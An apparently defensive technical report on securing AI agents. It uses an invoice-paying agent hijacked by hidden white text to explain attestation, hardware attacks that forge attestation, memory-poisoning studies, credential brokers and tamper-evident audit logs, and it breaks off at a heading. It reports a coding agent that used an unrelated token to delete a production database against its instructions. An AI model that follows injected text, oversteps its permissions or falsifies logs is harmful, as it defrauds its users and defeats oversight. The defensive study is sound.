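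Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, where it answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the more precise version on a GPU. Their design lets a company audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. The statement is accurate, but it doesn't show that the two models behave alike, and the difference in scores suggests they may not.

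The parties can reduce their dependence on a single chip maker by running the audit on several kinds of TEE. If one kind is broken, the results from the others are still valid. But every TEE receives the secret model and tests, so a flaw in any of them could leak both.

### Approved software and an unfamiliar invoice

Suppose the vendor is honest, the auditor was thorough and the bank's verifier works perfectly. The agent processes two invoices:

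| Check | Ordinary invoice | Invoice with white text |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the evidence | Valid | Valid |
| Nonce | Correct | Correct |
| Harness, prompt, tools and model | Approved | Approved |
| Account the agent asks to pay | The supplier's | The thief's |

Attestation can't distinguish these runs because the software is identical. An audit helps only as far as its tests resemble what the agent will encounter, and an attacker can write a new invoice after the audit. A model can also pass an attestation check and still behave badly, even on known tests. The compressed model that Schnabl and colleagues audited produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases on one benchmark, and a matching hash would show a customer only that they were using that model.

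How much people can learn about a program's behaviour from attestation depends on what they already know about the program. Engineers may be able to prove that a short account check always works, but they can't do the same for a language model. If the approved harness contains that check and every payment has to pass through it, attestation lets the bank rely on the check even though the harness runs on the vendor's server. The bank therefore gains more from attestation of the code that restricts the model than from attestation of the model itself.

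### Attesting to actions

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that collects evidence about what an agent does as well as which software it runs. AEGIS is designed for research computing clusters, where many people's jobs share machines and storage. It looks for agents that have valid permissions but follow an attacker's instructions.

1. Each job gets a profile that limits its files, network destinations, tools, running time and exchanges with other projects. A person can write the profile or choose a template, or a language model can derive it from the job description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number.
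2. A collector on each machine monitors six kinds of system call, including those that open files, connect to other computers and start programs.
3. Every second, the collector signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the summary with the profile. It also compares agents with one another, and raises an alert if one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards.
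5. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS slows the job, withdraws its access to files, suspends it or ends it and revokes its credentials.

AEGIS detected all four attacks that the researchers ran on a real machine, in each of three trials. Detection took about half a second, and between 50 and 519 bytes leaked in that time. The verifier used about 0.04% of the machine's processing capacity, but monitoring slowed some programs noticeably. Those that only opened or read files took 24% to 28% longer, which the researchers consider a worst case.

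In a separate set of simulated runs, a data-leak filter, a file audit and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks, and a system that analysed each agent separately caught none. AEGIS caught all four and raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions.

Four attacks are too few to show how AEGIS would perform against someone trying to evade it. The results also depended heavily on having the right rule for each attack. When the researchers removed any one of four specialised checks, AEGIS missed the corresponding attack. With only a basic list of permitted file locations, it missed all four attacks. One of those checks looks for known injection phrases and is off by default, so the default configuration would have caught three of the four attacks in this test.

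Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS can detect only what the profile forbids, and only after the action has begun. Half a second may be soon enough to stop a large data transfer, but by then the accounts agent could have paid the thief. AEGIS probably wouldn't detect that payment anyway, because it records that the agent connected to the bank and how much data it sent, but not the account number inside the encrypted request.

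AEGIS also requires trust in additional software. In ordinary attestation, a chip signs the evidence, but in AEGIS the signature comes from the collector, a program on the cluster's own machines. The evidence is reliable only if the collector, the kernel beneath it, the central verifier and the job scheduler are all sound. A separate supervising machine like Airlock's would protect the monitoring from an agent that takes over the kernel it runs on. AEGIS is designed for an operator who suspects the agents. A bank that suspects the operator can't rely on it, because the operator controls everything that produces the evidence.

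### Attacks on trusted hardware

Evidence from a chip can be trusted only as far as the chip can keep its signing key secret. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. One of them, Battering RAM, works on both Intel and AMD servers with a board that costs less than €50. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, notes that maintenance staff or a government could have the physical access it requires, and that the attack leaves no trace.

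The other two attacks came from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. WireTap uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the key that signs attestation reports for Intel's SGX, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on newer servers for about the same price. The memory encryption in these servers always turns the same data into the same encrypted form, so someone watching the connection can recognise repeated values and gradually work out a secret key.

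The researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server. They could then sign reports for software that wasn't running in a TEE. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, which let them pass the check for a confidential GPU while running AI software without any protection. An earlier TEE design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but manufacturers gave up its protection so that servers could encrypt far more memory.

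Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), says that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of what its technology protects against. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same position, and that Intel says it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. Both manufacturers assume that whoever runs the data centre keeps attackers away from the machines.

For *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built an interposer that makes the memory discard new data, so the processor continues with old data that still decrypts correctly. An attacker can install it in a server within minutes, and it works at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier attacks on this type of memory had to slow it down. On Intel's TDX, the researchers also used it to forge attestation reports.

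Some of the new attacks don't require opening the server. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that used only software to mislead an AMD processor's security component as the machine started. The attackers could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a later attack with similar results. AMD can at least correct flaws like these with updates. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD has listed a firmware update against Mior, dated 12 August, and planned another for server makers in December. Until a server has the updates, its operator could exploit the flaw.

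The operator is also the attacker in *TDXRay* (2026), which uses host software to trace a protected virtual machine's memory accesses. This can expose private information even without a forged report. The researchers notified companies that rely on such hardware to keep AI users' data private, including Apple, Google and OpenAI. In a notice about the research, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD classifies all the techniques as known and outside the threat model for its own processors.

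How much these attacks matter depends on who controls the server. If the vendor rents a machine from a large cloud company, the vendor's staff can't attach a board to the memory or change the hypervisor. An outsider would have to break into the data centre or bribe someone who works there. But if the vendor, which the bank suspects, runs the agent on its own server, it has the machine, the administrator's password and as much time as it needs. The vendor may also have a financial motive, because a forged report would let it run a cheaper model or skip the account check while still appearing to comply.

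The damage from a stolen attestation key also extends well beyond one machine. Chuang and colleagues could use the key they obtained to sign forged reports on any processor, so a vendor wouldn't need to attack the server the bank is checking.

They describe two remedies that some operators of TEE systems are adopting: verifying that the hardware is in a secure data centre, and accepting evidence only from individual processors known to be in safe locations. The bank could require the vendor to use a cloud company that they both trust, and accept reports only from that company's processors. The bank would then depend on the cloud company as well as the chip maker, which is still better than depending on the vendor. For the payment itself, the bank can avoid the problem by getting the list of registered accounts from Alice's company and checking the payee on its own computers.

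## Protecting credentials, memory and configuration

Attestation can show the bank which harness a server loaded, but the accounts agent also depends on stored data. It needs a credential for the bank, keeps notes about suppliers and reads its settings from files. The company wants to keep the credential secret and to prevent anyone from corrupting or destroying the notes, the settings or its own records. Encryption helps keep the credential secret but does little to protect files from destruction, because an intruder can delete a file without being able to read it. A backup lets the company restore damaged or deleted data, but if it includes the credential, it gives an intruder another copy to steal.

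### Credential brokers

*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found keys in shell start-up files, in agents' working folders and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. An agent with command-line access can open files like these, and instructions hidden in a document can cause it to send the keys to an attacker.

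Under the AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the model "MUST NOT have access" to credentials. Leaving the keys out of the prompt isn't enough to meet this requirement, because they also have to be somewhere the agent's tools can't reach.

A credential broker is a separate service that holds a key and uses it for the agent. A payment would go through these steps:

1. The model proposes a payment, and the harness sends the request to the broker without any bank credential.
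2. The broker authenticates the agent, for example by its workload certificate.
3. The broker checks the request against its rules.
4. If the rules allow the payment, the broker adds the bank credential and sends the request to the bank.
5. The broker removes any secrets from the bank's reply, in case an error message repeats them, and returns the rest.

In *Caging the Agents*, the broker runs in its own container beside each agent. Someone who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker but can't copy the keys. The broker also limits the number, size and destinations of requests.

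*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested one such product, Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code specified a connection by name and completed an authenticated call without holding a reusable credential. Requests to unrelated sites received no credential. The researchers used their own account and read-only requests, so the test shows that the separation can work but not how well the product would withstand a determined attacker.

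### Vaults, hardware keys and sealed keys

A vault is an encrypted store that gives secrets to programs it has authenticated. Otsuka and colleagues report that version 1.21 of HashiCorp Vault accepts a SPIFFE identity, so an agent doesn't need a separate password to open the vault. With a vault, the company can keep keys out of configuration files and replace them in one place. But an ordinary vault gives the key to the agent's software, which then holds it in memory. Some vaults work more like brokers and never expose the key to the agent. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), developers still handle agents' secrets ad hoc, without standard practices.

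A security chip can also generate a private key and never release it. The harness sends the chip data, and the chip returns a signature. A thief who copies the whole disk therefore can't sign with that key on another machine. This works only with services that accept signatures, because an agent has to send a password or an API key to the service in full. Kasselman and colleagues recommend such hardware where it is available but don't require it.

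*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes hardware-held keys for agents, modelled on the passkeys people use to log in. Each service has a separate key, and trusted software, not the agent, identifies the service requesting a signature. A fake bank page therefore couldn't obtain a signature that the real bank would accept. The design also lets people approve individual actions and sign mandates that state what the agent may do.

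Sealing ties a secret to approved software. The chip encrypts the key K and decrypts it only if the register that holds the machine's measurements has the right value:

release K only if R(now) = R(approved)

If the vendor removes the account check from the harness, R changes and the chip withholds the key. The altered agent can't log in to the bank, even if the bank never asks for attestation. Every legitimate update changes R too, so the company has to seal the key to the new version before installing that version. Once the chip releases a sealed key, an intruder who exploits the running harness can copy it. A stronger arrangement keeps the key inside the chip, which signs with it only while R has the approved value.

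| Where the bank key is | Can the agent's software read it? | Is a copy of the agent's disk enough to use it? | Can a manipulated agent still request a payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary vault | Yes, after retrieving it | No | Yes |
| Sealed to approved software | Yes, after the chip releases it | No | Yes |
| Inside a chip | No | No | Yes |
| Credential broker | No | No | Yes |

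### Checking the request as well as the requester

After reading the white text, the agent can ask the broker to pay £4,200 into the thief's account without stealing the bank key. The request comes from the genuine agent, so a broker that checks only who is making the request will add the credential. The broker is then a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

The broker therefore has to check the payment itself, which is easier when the request is narrow. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) replaces the key with a non-transferable permission for a tightly defined action, and its broker accepts only requests in a fixed format. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for testing it against prompt injection and tool misuse.

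Compare two actions that a broker could offer the accounts agent:

```
send_payment(account, amount)
pay_invoice(invoice_number)
```

With the first, the model supplies the account number, so the broker has to compare it with the supplier database. With the second, the broker gets the account from the database and the amount from the company's purchase records, which leaves the model no way to submit the thief's account number. White text could still make the agent pay the wrong invoice, so the broker would also need to check that the company has approved that invoice and hasn't already paid it.

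A broker can't control credentials it doesn't hold. NIST warns that agents may find orphaned credentials, old ones that nobody manages, and use them to gain further access. An agent can also ask the user for a password. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation for requesting more input from the user partway through a task. NIST notes that it could be used to collect credentials, despite the protocol's warning against this. If Alice types her bank password into the agent's window, the model can read it and the agent can use it without the broker.

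### How one invoice can affect later sessions

Many agents keep a memory so that they don't start each task from nothing. The harness saves notes when a session ends and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in later sessions. If M(t) is the memory after session t, then:

input(t) = request(t) + retrieve(M(t−1), request(t))

M(t) = update(M(t−1), session(t))

Suppose the white text says that a supplier called Acme has moved to a new account. The bank blocks that day's payment, but the harness saves the new account number as a note about Acme. A month later, Alice asks the agent to pay an Acme invoice that contains no hidden text. The agent retrieves the note and proposes the thief's account again. By then, its input may no longer show that the number came from an outsider.

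Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested how far such notes spread in five open-source memory systems. They added one malicious passage to a tool result in the first session and then gave the agent ordinary tasks. In a second round, another model had improved the passage through trial runs. These are the results for agents running GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Memory system | Runs with a later attack, original text | Runs with a later attack, improved text | Later tasks affected, improved text |
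|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 29.8% |

Much of the difference came from retrieval. Graphiti stored the original text in 98% of runs but returned it in only a third of later tasks. When the researchers first filled the memories with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack had to compete with more stored text and affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. Even then, it succeeded at least once in 45% of Memora's runs.

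In all five systems, the malicious text also spread to new notes. An agent that followed the instruction might record what it had done, and that record served as a precedent, so deleting the original note may not be enough. Waiting doesn't help much either. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), an attack planted through one email still had a high success rate after 100 harmless sessions.

### Screening what the agent remembers

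In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attack, GhostWriter, and a defence. The attack arrives by email or calendar invitation. In one scenario, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends messages meant for that colleague to the attacker. Across five memory designs and four models, agents stored about 98% of the malicious messages, and about 60% of the attacks later changed what the agent did.

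Prompt-injection filters helped little. One trained detector caught none of the attack messages. GPT-5.4 mini caught 85% of those written as commands but only 6% of those written as polite requests or as false facts that don't look like attacks, such as "Acme's new account is 73320418."

The defence, AM-Sentry, has a model score each proposed memory before saving it, and ordinary code applies the thresholds. Its middle setting uses two formulas, with every score between 0 and 1:

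usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

AM-Sentry saves the memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. Contact information has a type score of only 0.1, and an unknown sender has an origin score of 0. If the model classes the thief's account number as contact information, its vulnerability is 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1. If the model also rates the number as essential but untrustworthy, its usefulness is 0.6, so AM-Sentry would save it.

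In the strictest setting, a model applies a seven-point checklist and rejects anything it classifies as something that could redirect messages or enable unauthorised actions. A second model then checks whether the first was manipulated. With another screen at retrieval, this setting reduced successful attacks to below 12% on average for three models and 20% for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The agents remained nearly as useful as before. But Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence, and they chose the formulas' weights by intuition. An attacker who can test messages against the checklist would probably do better.

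Screening also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four simple defences on harmless conversations. They used at most 4.5% more tokens and caused no detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. One defence, which judged memories at retrieval, withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A reviewer judged only 2 of 50 sampled removals justified. If a filter like this hid a note that Alice had disputed an invoice, the agent might pay the invoice.

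### Recording where memories came from

Provenance labels, like those in FIDES, can record the source of each memory. The harness has to attach the labels, because a model could be talked into applying the wrong one. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, apply this idea to the whole life of a memory:

1. The harness labels everything from tools, files and websites as untrusted and stores it in blocks that nobody can edit.
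2. As in FIDES, the main model sees only a reference to an untrusted memory, and a second model without tools can search the text.
3. If the main model needs the text, or wants to use it in a sensitive tool call, a gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.
4. The user or a separate model accepts or rejects the value.

A proof checked in Lean shows that every argument reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved by someone for that tool. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and the display is accurate, and it doesn't show that the approvals were wise.

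On an earlier version of the Trojan Hippo tests, 80% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent running Kimi K2.5 with an ordinary retrieval memory. With PerMIT, 10% succeeded when the gate accepted everything and none did when a model made the decisions. Kimi scored 89 out of 100 on ordinary tasks when it checked values itself, but only 50 when a small separate model checked them. Jiang and colleagues haven't tested attackers who adapt their text to the model at the gate.

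An approval in PerMIT also applies to any later use of the same value with the same tool. If Alice approves paying a second supplier's invoice into that supplier's account, the agent can later pay Acme's invoice into the same account without asking again. The company would still need a rule that links each account to its supplier.

Labels are easy to lose. When a long task fills the model's input, many coding agents replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes how the summary can keep an outsider's text but lose the record of where it came from. The remedy is to attach the source to everything written to memory, which the security organisation OWASP also recommends. PerMIT treats a summary of untrusted text as untrusted too.

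The accounts agent can use its notes to remember that Acme sends invoices late, but it doesn't need to remember Acme's bank details because it can read the account number from the supplier database each time.

### Protecting skills and settings

An agent may also load skills (folders of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of task) and configuration files that set its tools and permissions. An attacker who gets the agent to edit one of these can affect every later session that loads it. Unlike memory, these files rarely need to change during a task, so the company can make them read-only for the agent.

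A read-only mount makes a folder visible inside the sandbox while the operating system refuses all writes to it. The agent can read its invoice skill but can't add a line to it. This protection fails if the agent can change the mount or write to the same folder by another path. The agent also shouldn't be able to create a new skill in another folder that the harness searches.

Signatures protect the files before they reach the sandbox. A reviewer signs a list containing the hash of every file in the skill, and the harness checks the signature and the hashes before loading anything. The signing key stays on another machine, because otherwise the agent could sign its own changes. The list should include a version number so that nobody can replace the skill with an older signed version that has a known flaw. The harness will still load any malicious line that the reviewer missed.

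Memory has to stay writable, so the company needs a way to undo changes. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends integrity checks, version history, expiry dates and rollback, as in databases and file systems. It cautions that a tamper-evident format can show that an entry was changed, but not whether its content is harmful. For example, a note that the harness saved from a malicious invoice would pass every integrity check.

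If the company saves a snapshot of the agent's memory after each session, it can return to the last one from before the agent opened the invoice. It should then review later notes before restoring them, since some may contain the attack. If all forty copies of the accounts agent share one memory, the company has to review what every copy wrote.

### A deleted production database

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in the post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway.

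The agent searched for a credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's interface, which required no confirmation, and deleted the production database in nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands.

Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane's team spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

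Railway later recovered all the data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane, who wrote before the recovery, complains that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account.

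A token limited to the test environment couldn't have deleted the production volume. But if PocketOS also needed to manage domains in production, an environment limit wouldn't have been enough, and it would have needed a credential that could only change domains. A broker could have enforced that limit without Railway's help by keeping the broad token out of the agent's reach and accepting only requests about domains.

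Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its programming interface (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026), and it also delays deleting the backups. This would have let PocketOS undo the mistake at once, but it helps only if someone notices in time. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon would be gone by Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen.

The location of a backup and the credentials that can delete it determine what it protects against:

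| Backup | If an agent deletes the volume | If an agent has full access to the hosting account |
|---|---|---|
| In the same volume | Lost | Lost |
| In separate storage in the same project | Survives | Lost if the agent deletes the project |
| In another account | Survives | Survives unless the agent finds that account's credential |
| In another account, write-once | Survives | Survives until the retention period ends |

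The second row describes a common compromise. Railway offers a service that continuously copies a database's changes to a separate storage area, so a customer can restore the database to any moment in the period covered. Restoring this way loses far less data than using a three-month-old copy. But a user in a Railway forum thread, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, points out that deleting a project also deletes the storage areas inside it, after the same 48-hour delay.

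Write-once storage lets users add backups but not change or delete them before a fixed date. In its strictest form, even an administrator can't move that date forward. If PocketOS had stored hourly backups this way, it would have lost at most about an hour of bookings, whatever the token could do at Railway. Its production system would have needed only a credential for adding backups.

The company also has to store the backups' decryption key outside the system they protect, or the same deletion could make them unreadable. And it has to keep backups for longer than a problem might go unnoticed. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, but a false note in an agent's memory might not matter until Acme's next invoice, and by then 30 days of backups could all contain it.

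## Keeping audit logs that an agent cannot rewrite

To choose a backup from before the false note, the company has to find out when the agent opened the invoice and what it did afterwards. It can look this up in an audit log, a record used to reconstruct past events. The log has to contain the details needed for this, and the company needs a way to tell whether the agent, an intruder or the operator has changed them.

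### What to record

The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires at least these details:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the decision to allow or refuse it
- the time, and an identifier that links related entries
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of access, and its cause

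For the £4,200 payment, these details would show that the accounts agent asked the bank to make a payment for Alice at 10:02 and that the bank allowed it, but not who received the money. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the AIMS minimum omits the arguments that determine an action's effect, which for a payment are the account number and the amount.

An agent's log also needs details that ordinary software can do without, because the same harness can act differently with another model or another document in its input. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose entries that include the tool's arguments and results, the rule that allowed the action, any human approval, the sources the agent had read, hashes of its code, and any delegation from another agent. With the model version added, the entry for the payment might look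 like this:

```json
{
  "number": 48213,
  "time": "2026-11-12T10:02:14Z",
  "request_id": "invoice-1182-07",
  "agent": "spiffe://example.com/ns/agents/roles/invoice-agent",
  "instance": "copy-17",
  "user": "alice",
  "token_hash": "b80c...",
  "resource": "bank-payments",
  "action": "send_payment",
  "arguments": { "account": "73320418", "amount": "4200.00 GBP" },
  "decision": "allow",
  "rule_version": "payments-12",
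  "human_approval": null,
  "risk_state": "normal",
  "revocation": null,
  "model": "vendor-model-2026-10",
  "harness_hash": "9f2c...",
  "inputs": [
    { "source": "request from alice", "hash": "07d1..." },
    { "source": "email attachment invoice_1182.pdf", "hash": "41ab..." }
  ],
  "result": "paid, bank reference 5531",
  "previous_hash": "c07e..."
}
```

An investigator could tell from this entry that the agent never looked up the account, because the supplier database isn't among the inputs. The hash identifies the attachment, and a stored copy of that file would reveal the white text. However, the entry lists only what the model had read, not which input the account number came from. Tracing the number to its source would require labels like those in FIDES.

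The entry contains a hash of the access token rather than the token itself, because anyone who could read the log might otherwise use the token. The logger should also write a shorter entry before it sends the payment. Otherwise, if it crashed before logging the result, the log would have no record of the payment.

### Moving the log out of the agent's reach

An audit log is safer when it is written outside the sandbox by a component that already handles the agent's requests, such as the credential broker or the network proxy. The harness can also write the log, but an agent with a command line may be able to edit the harness or its files. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization service on a separate machine logs every authentication attempt and every decision about a tool call.

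The company should then store the log where the logger can add new entries but not change or delete existing ones. Write-once storage, which also protects backups, is suitable. With weaker storage, an administrator may still be able to alter old entries, so the log also needs a way to reveal changes.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the logger computes a hash for each entry e(i) from the entry itself and the previous hash:

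h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ e(i))

The symbol ‖ means the two are joined end to end. A security chip's register records measurements in much the same way. If someone changes the account number in entry 500, h(500) changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor can recompute the chain from the beginning and find the first mismatch.

But computing these hashes requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can change entry 500 and recompute all the later hashes to make the chain consistent again. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds, even for a million entries.

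### Keys that the logger erases

In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey published a way to protect old entries from an intruder who takes over the logging machine. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' work, builds on this tradition. In simplified form, the method has three steps:

1. The logger starts with a secret key K(0), and a trusted party elsewhere has a copy.
2. For each entry, the logger uses the current key to compute a tag, t(i) = H(K(i), h(i)), and stores it with the entry.
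3. It derives the next key, K(i+1) = H(K(i)), and erases K(i).

An intruder who arrives just before entry 500 finds K(500) and can forge every entry from then on. To alter entry 499, they would need K(499), which the logger has erased and which nobody can compute from K(500). The trusted party can derive every key from K(0) and check all the tags.

The intruder can still delete entries from the end of the log, and the trusted party will notice only if it knows there should be more entries. The method also does little against a dishonest operator, who could have saved K(0) at the start.

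### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the newest hash in a chain, an auditor needs every entry after it. For an early entry in a log of a million, that means almost the whole log, including payments that are none of the auditor's business. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. For four entries:

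root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

where a, b, c and d are the hashes of the entries. To check the third entry, the auditor computes c from it and needs only two more hashes, d and H(a ‖ b), to recompute the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a million entries:

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9, so 20 hashes
20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The company could therefore prove to the bank that the log contains the entry for one payment, without revealing its other suppliers. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses Merkle trees at very large scale. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs only a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events.

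### Lodging the newest hash with an outsider

A Merkle root has the same weakness as a hash chain, because an operator who rewrites the log can also compute a new root. The company therefore has to give the newest hash or root to an outsider who will keep it and whom it doesn't control. If the company later rewrites an entry, the log will no longer match the outsider's copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise says that if the operator runs an append-only log, others still have to trust the operator.

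Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each layer on a log of 10,000 artificial events. They tampered with it at ten positions and recorded how often their verifier noticed:

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With roots lodged outside |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a second, consistent history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

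The hash chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later hash depended on it. The Merkle trees detected these changes, but only the externally stored roots revealed replacement of the entire log.

The full system added about 48 millionths of a second to a typical event and stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. The researchers put the roots on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. They estimate that publishing one root per 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum chain.

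Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain for parties that haven't agreed on anyone to trust, and say that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for those that have. Alice's company doesn't need a blockchain because it already deals with the bank. It could include the newest hash from its log in every payment request, and the bank could store the hash with the payment.

An intruder can rewrite whatever the logger has added since it last sent out a root hash. If the logger records one event a second and sends out a root hash every 100 events, the intruder can rewrite up to 100 seconds of history. Combining this method with key erasure helps to cover the gap.

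### Events that never reached the log

All these methods protect an entry's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed it since the logger wrote it. They don't establish that the log is complete or that its entries are true. If the agent pays a thief by a route the logger doesn't cover, the chain will still verify, even though the payment is missing from the log.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding harness's own log, then altered the harness to log falsehoods. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

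Harnesses can also lose information accidentally. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. The researchers found missing tool calls in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

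Reading the log more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked models and people whether anyone had altered them. The last row of this table comes from a different set of logs, with 66 alterations, which the researchers compared automatically with a second record:

| Method | Altered logs detected | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
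| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with a second record | 97% | 0% |

A program outside the harness wrote the second record, logging all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers then looked for items that appeared in only the second record or only the harness's log. The comparison also revealed all 28 deliberate falsehoods that the hash chain had missed. On SWE-agent's unaltered logs, it reported the missing tool calls, which were real omissions.

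The comparison has limits. When the researchers gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add undetectable falsehoods, it succeeded by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the log. A one-line change to the rules stopped this. The comparison also can't detect a change to the text of a run's final tool result, because the harness never sends that result to the model. Whoever runs the second record could also tamper with it. For one set of runs, the researchers ruled this out by obtaining the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, which matched exactly.

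### Reconciling the log with the bank

For payments, a second record already exists, because the bank keeps its own. Accounts departments routinely compare their books with bank statements, and Alice's company can do the same with the agent's log:

| Agent's log | Bank's record | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Same payment | The log is correct |
| Nothing | Payment | The log lost an entry, the agent used another route, or someone else used the account |
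| Payment | Nothing | The payment failed, or the entry is false |
| Payment | Different payee or amount | Something changed the request or the log |

Without a record separate from the agent's own log, nobody can confirm a claim like "the agent logs every payment". Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories, one in which the log is complete and one in which the agent also made a payment that it didn't log. The log is identical in both, so an auditor who has only the log can't tell which is real.

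A single exception can disprove a claim. Suppose the company says that a person approved every payment to a new account in November. Zhao recommends settling in advance which policy and period the claim covers, which records would decide it and who writes those records. If the bank's record shows such a payment and the authorization server's complete log contains no matching approval, the claim is false. If the server has lost its log for that day, the verdict should be "undecidable", and the missing log is itself a fault.

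Outside parties have no record of some actions. If the agent reads Alice's private files and sends nothing, only the company's own systems can record the access. The operating system or file server should therefore log file access separately from the harness.

### A model's explanation of what it did

Suppose the log also contains the model's explanation: "I used the new account because the supplier confirmed the change." The hash chain protects that sentence from undetected changes, but the sentence may be false. Even if the model isn't repeating an attacker's lie, its stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the payment, since an explanation is just more text that the model generates. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log because it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and providers may forbid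 customers to log it.

Reasoning can still help an investigator decide where to look, as long as the log keeps it separate from facts that other systems have confirmed. Readers are bad at separating the two themselves. When Dai and colleagues asked three models to label the evidence behind their answers, the models overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share that rested on more than the agent's own words.

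### Evidence packages

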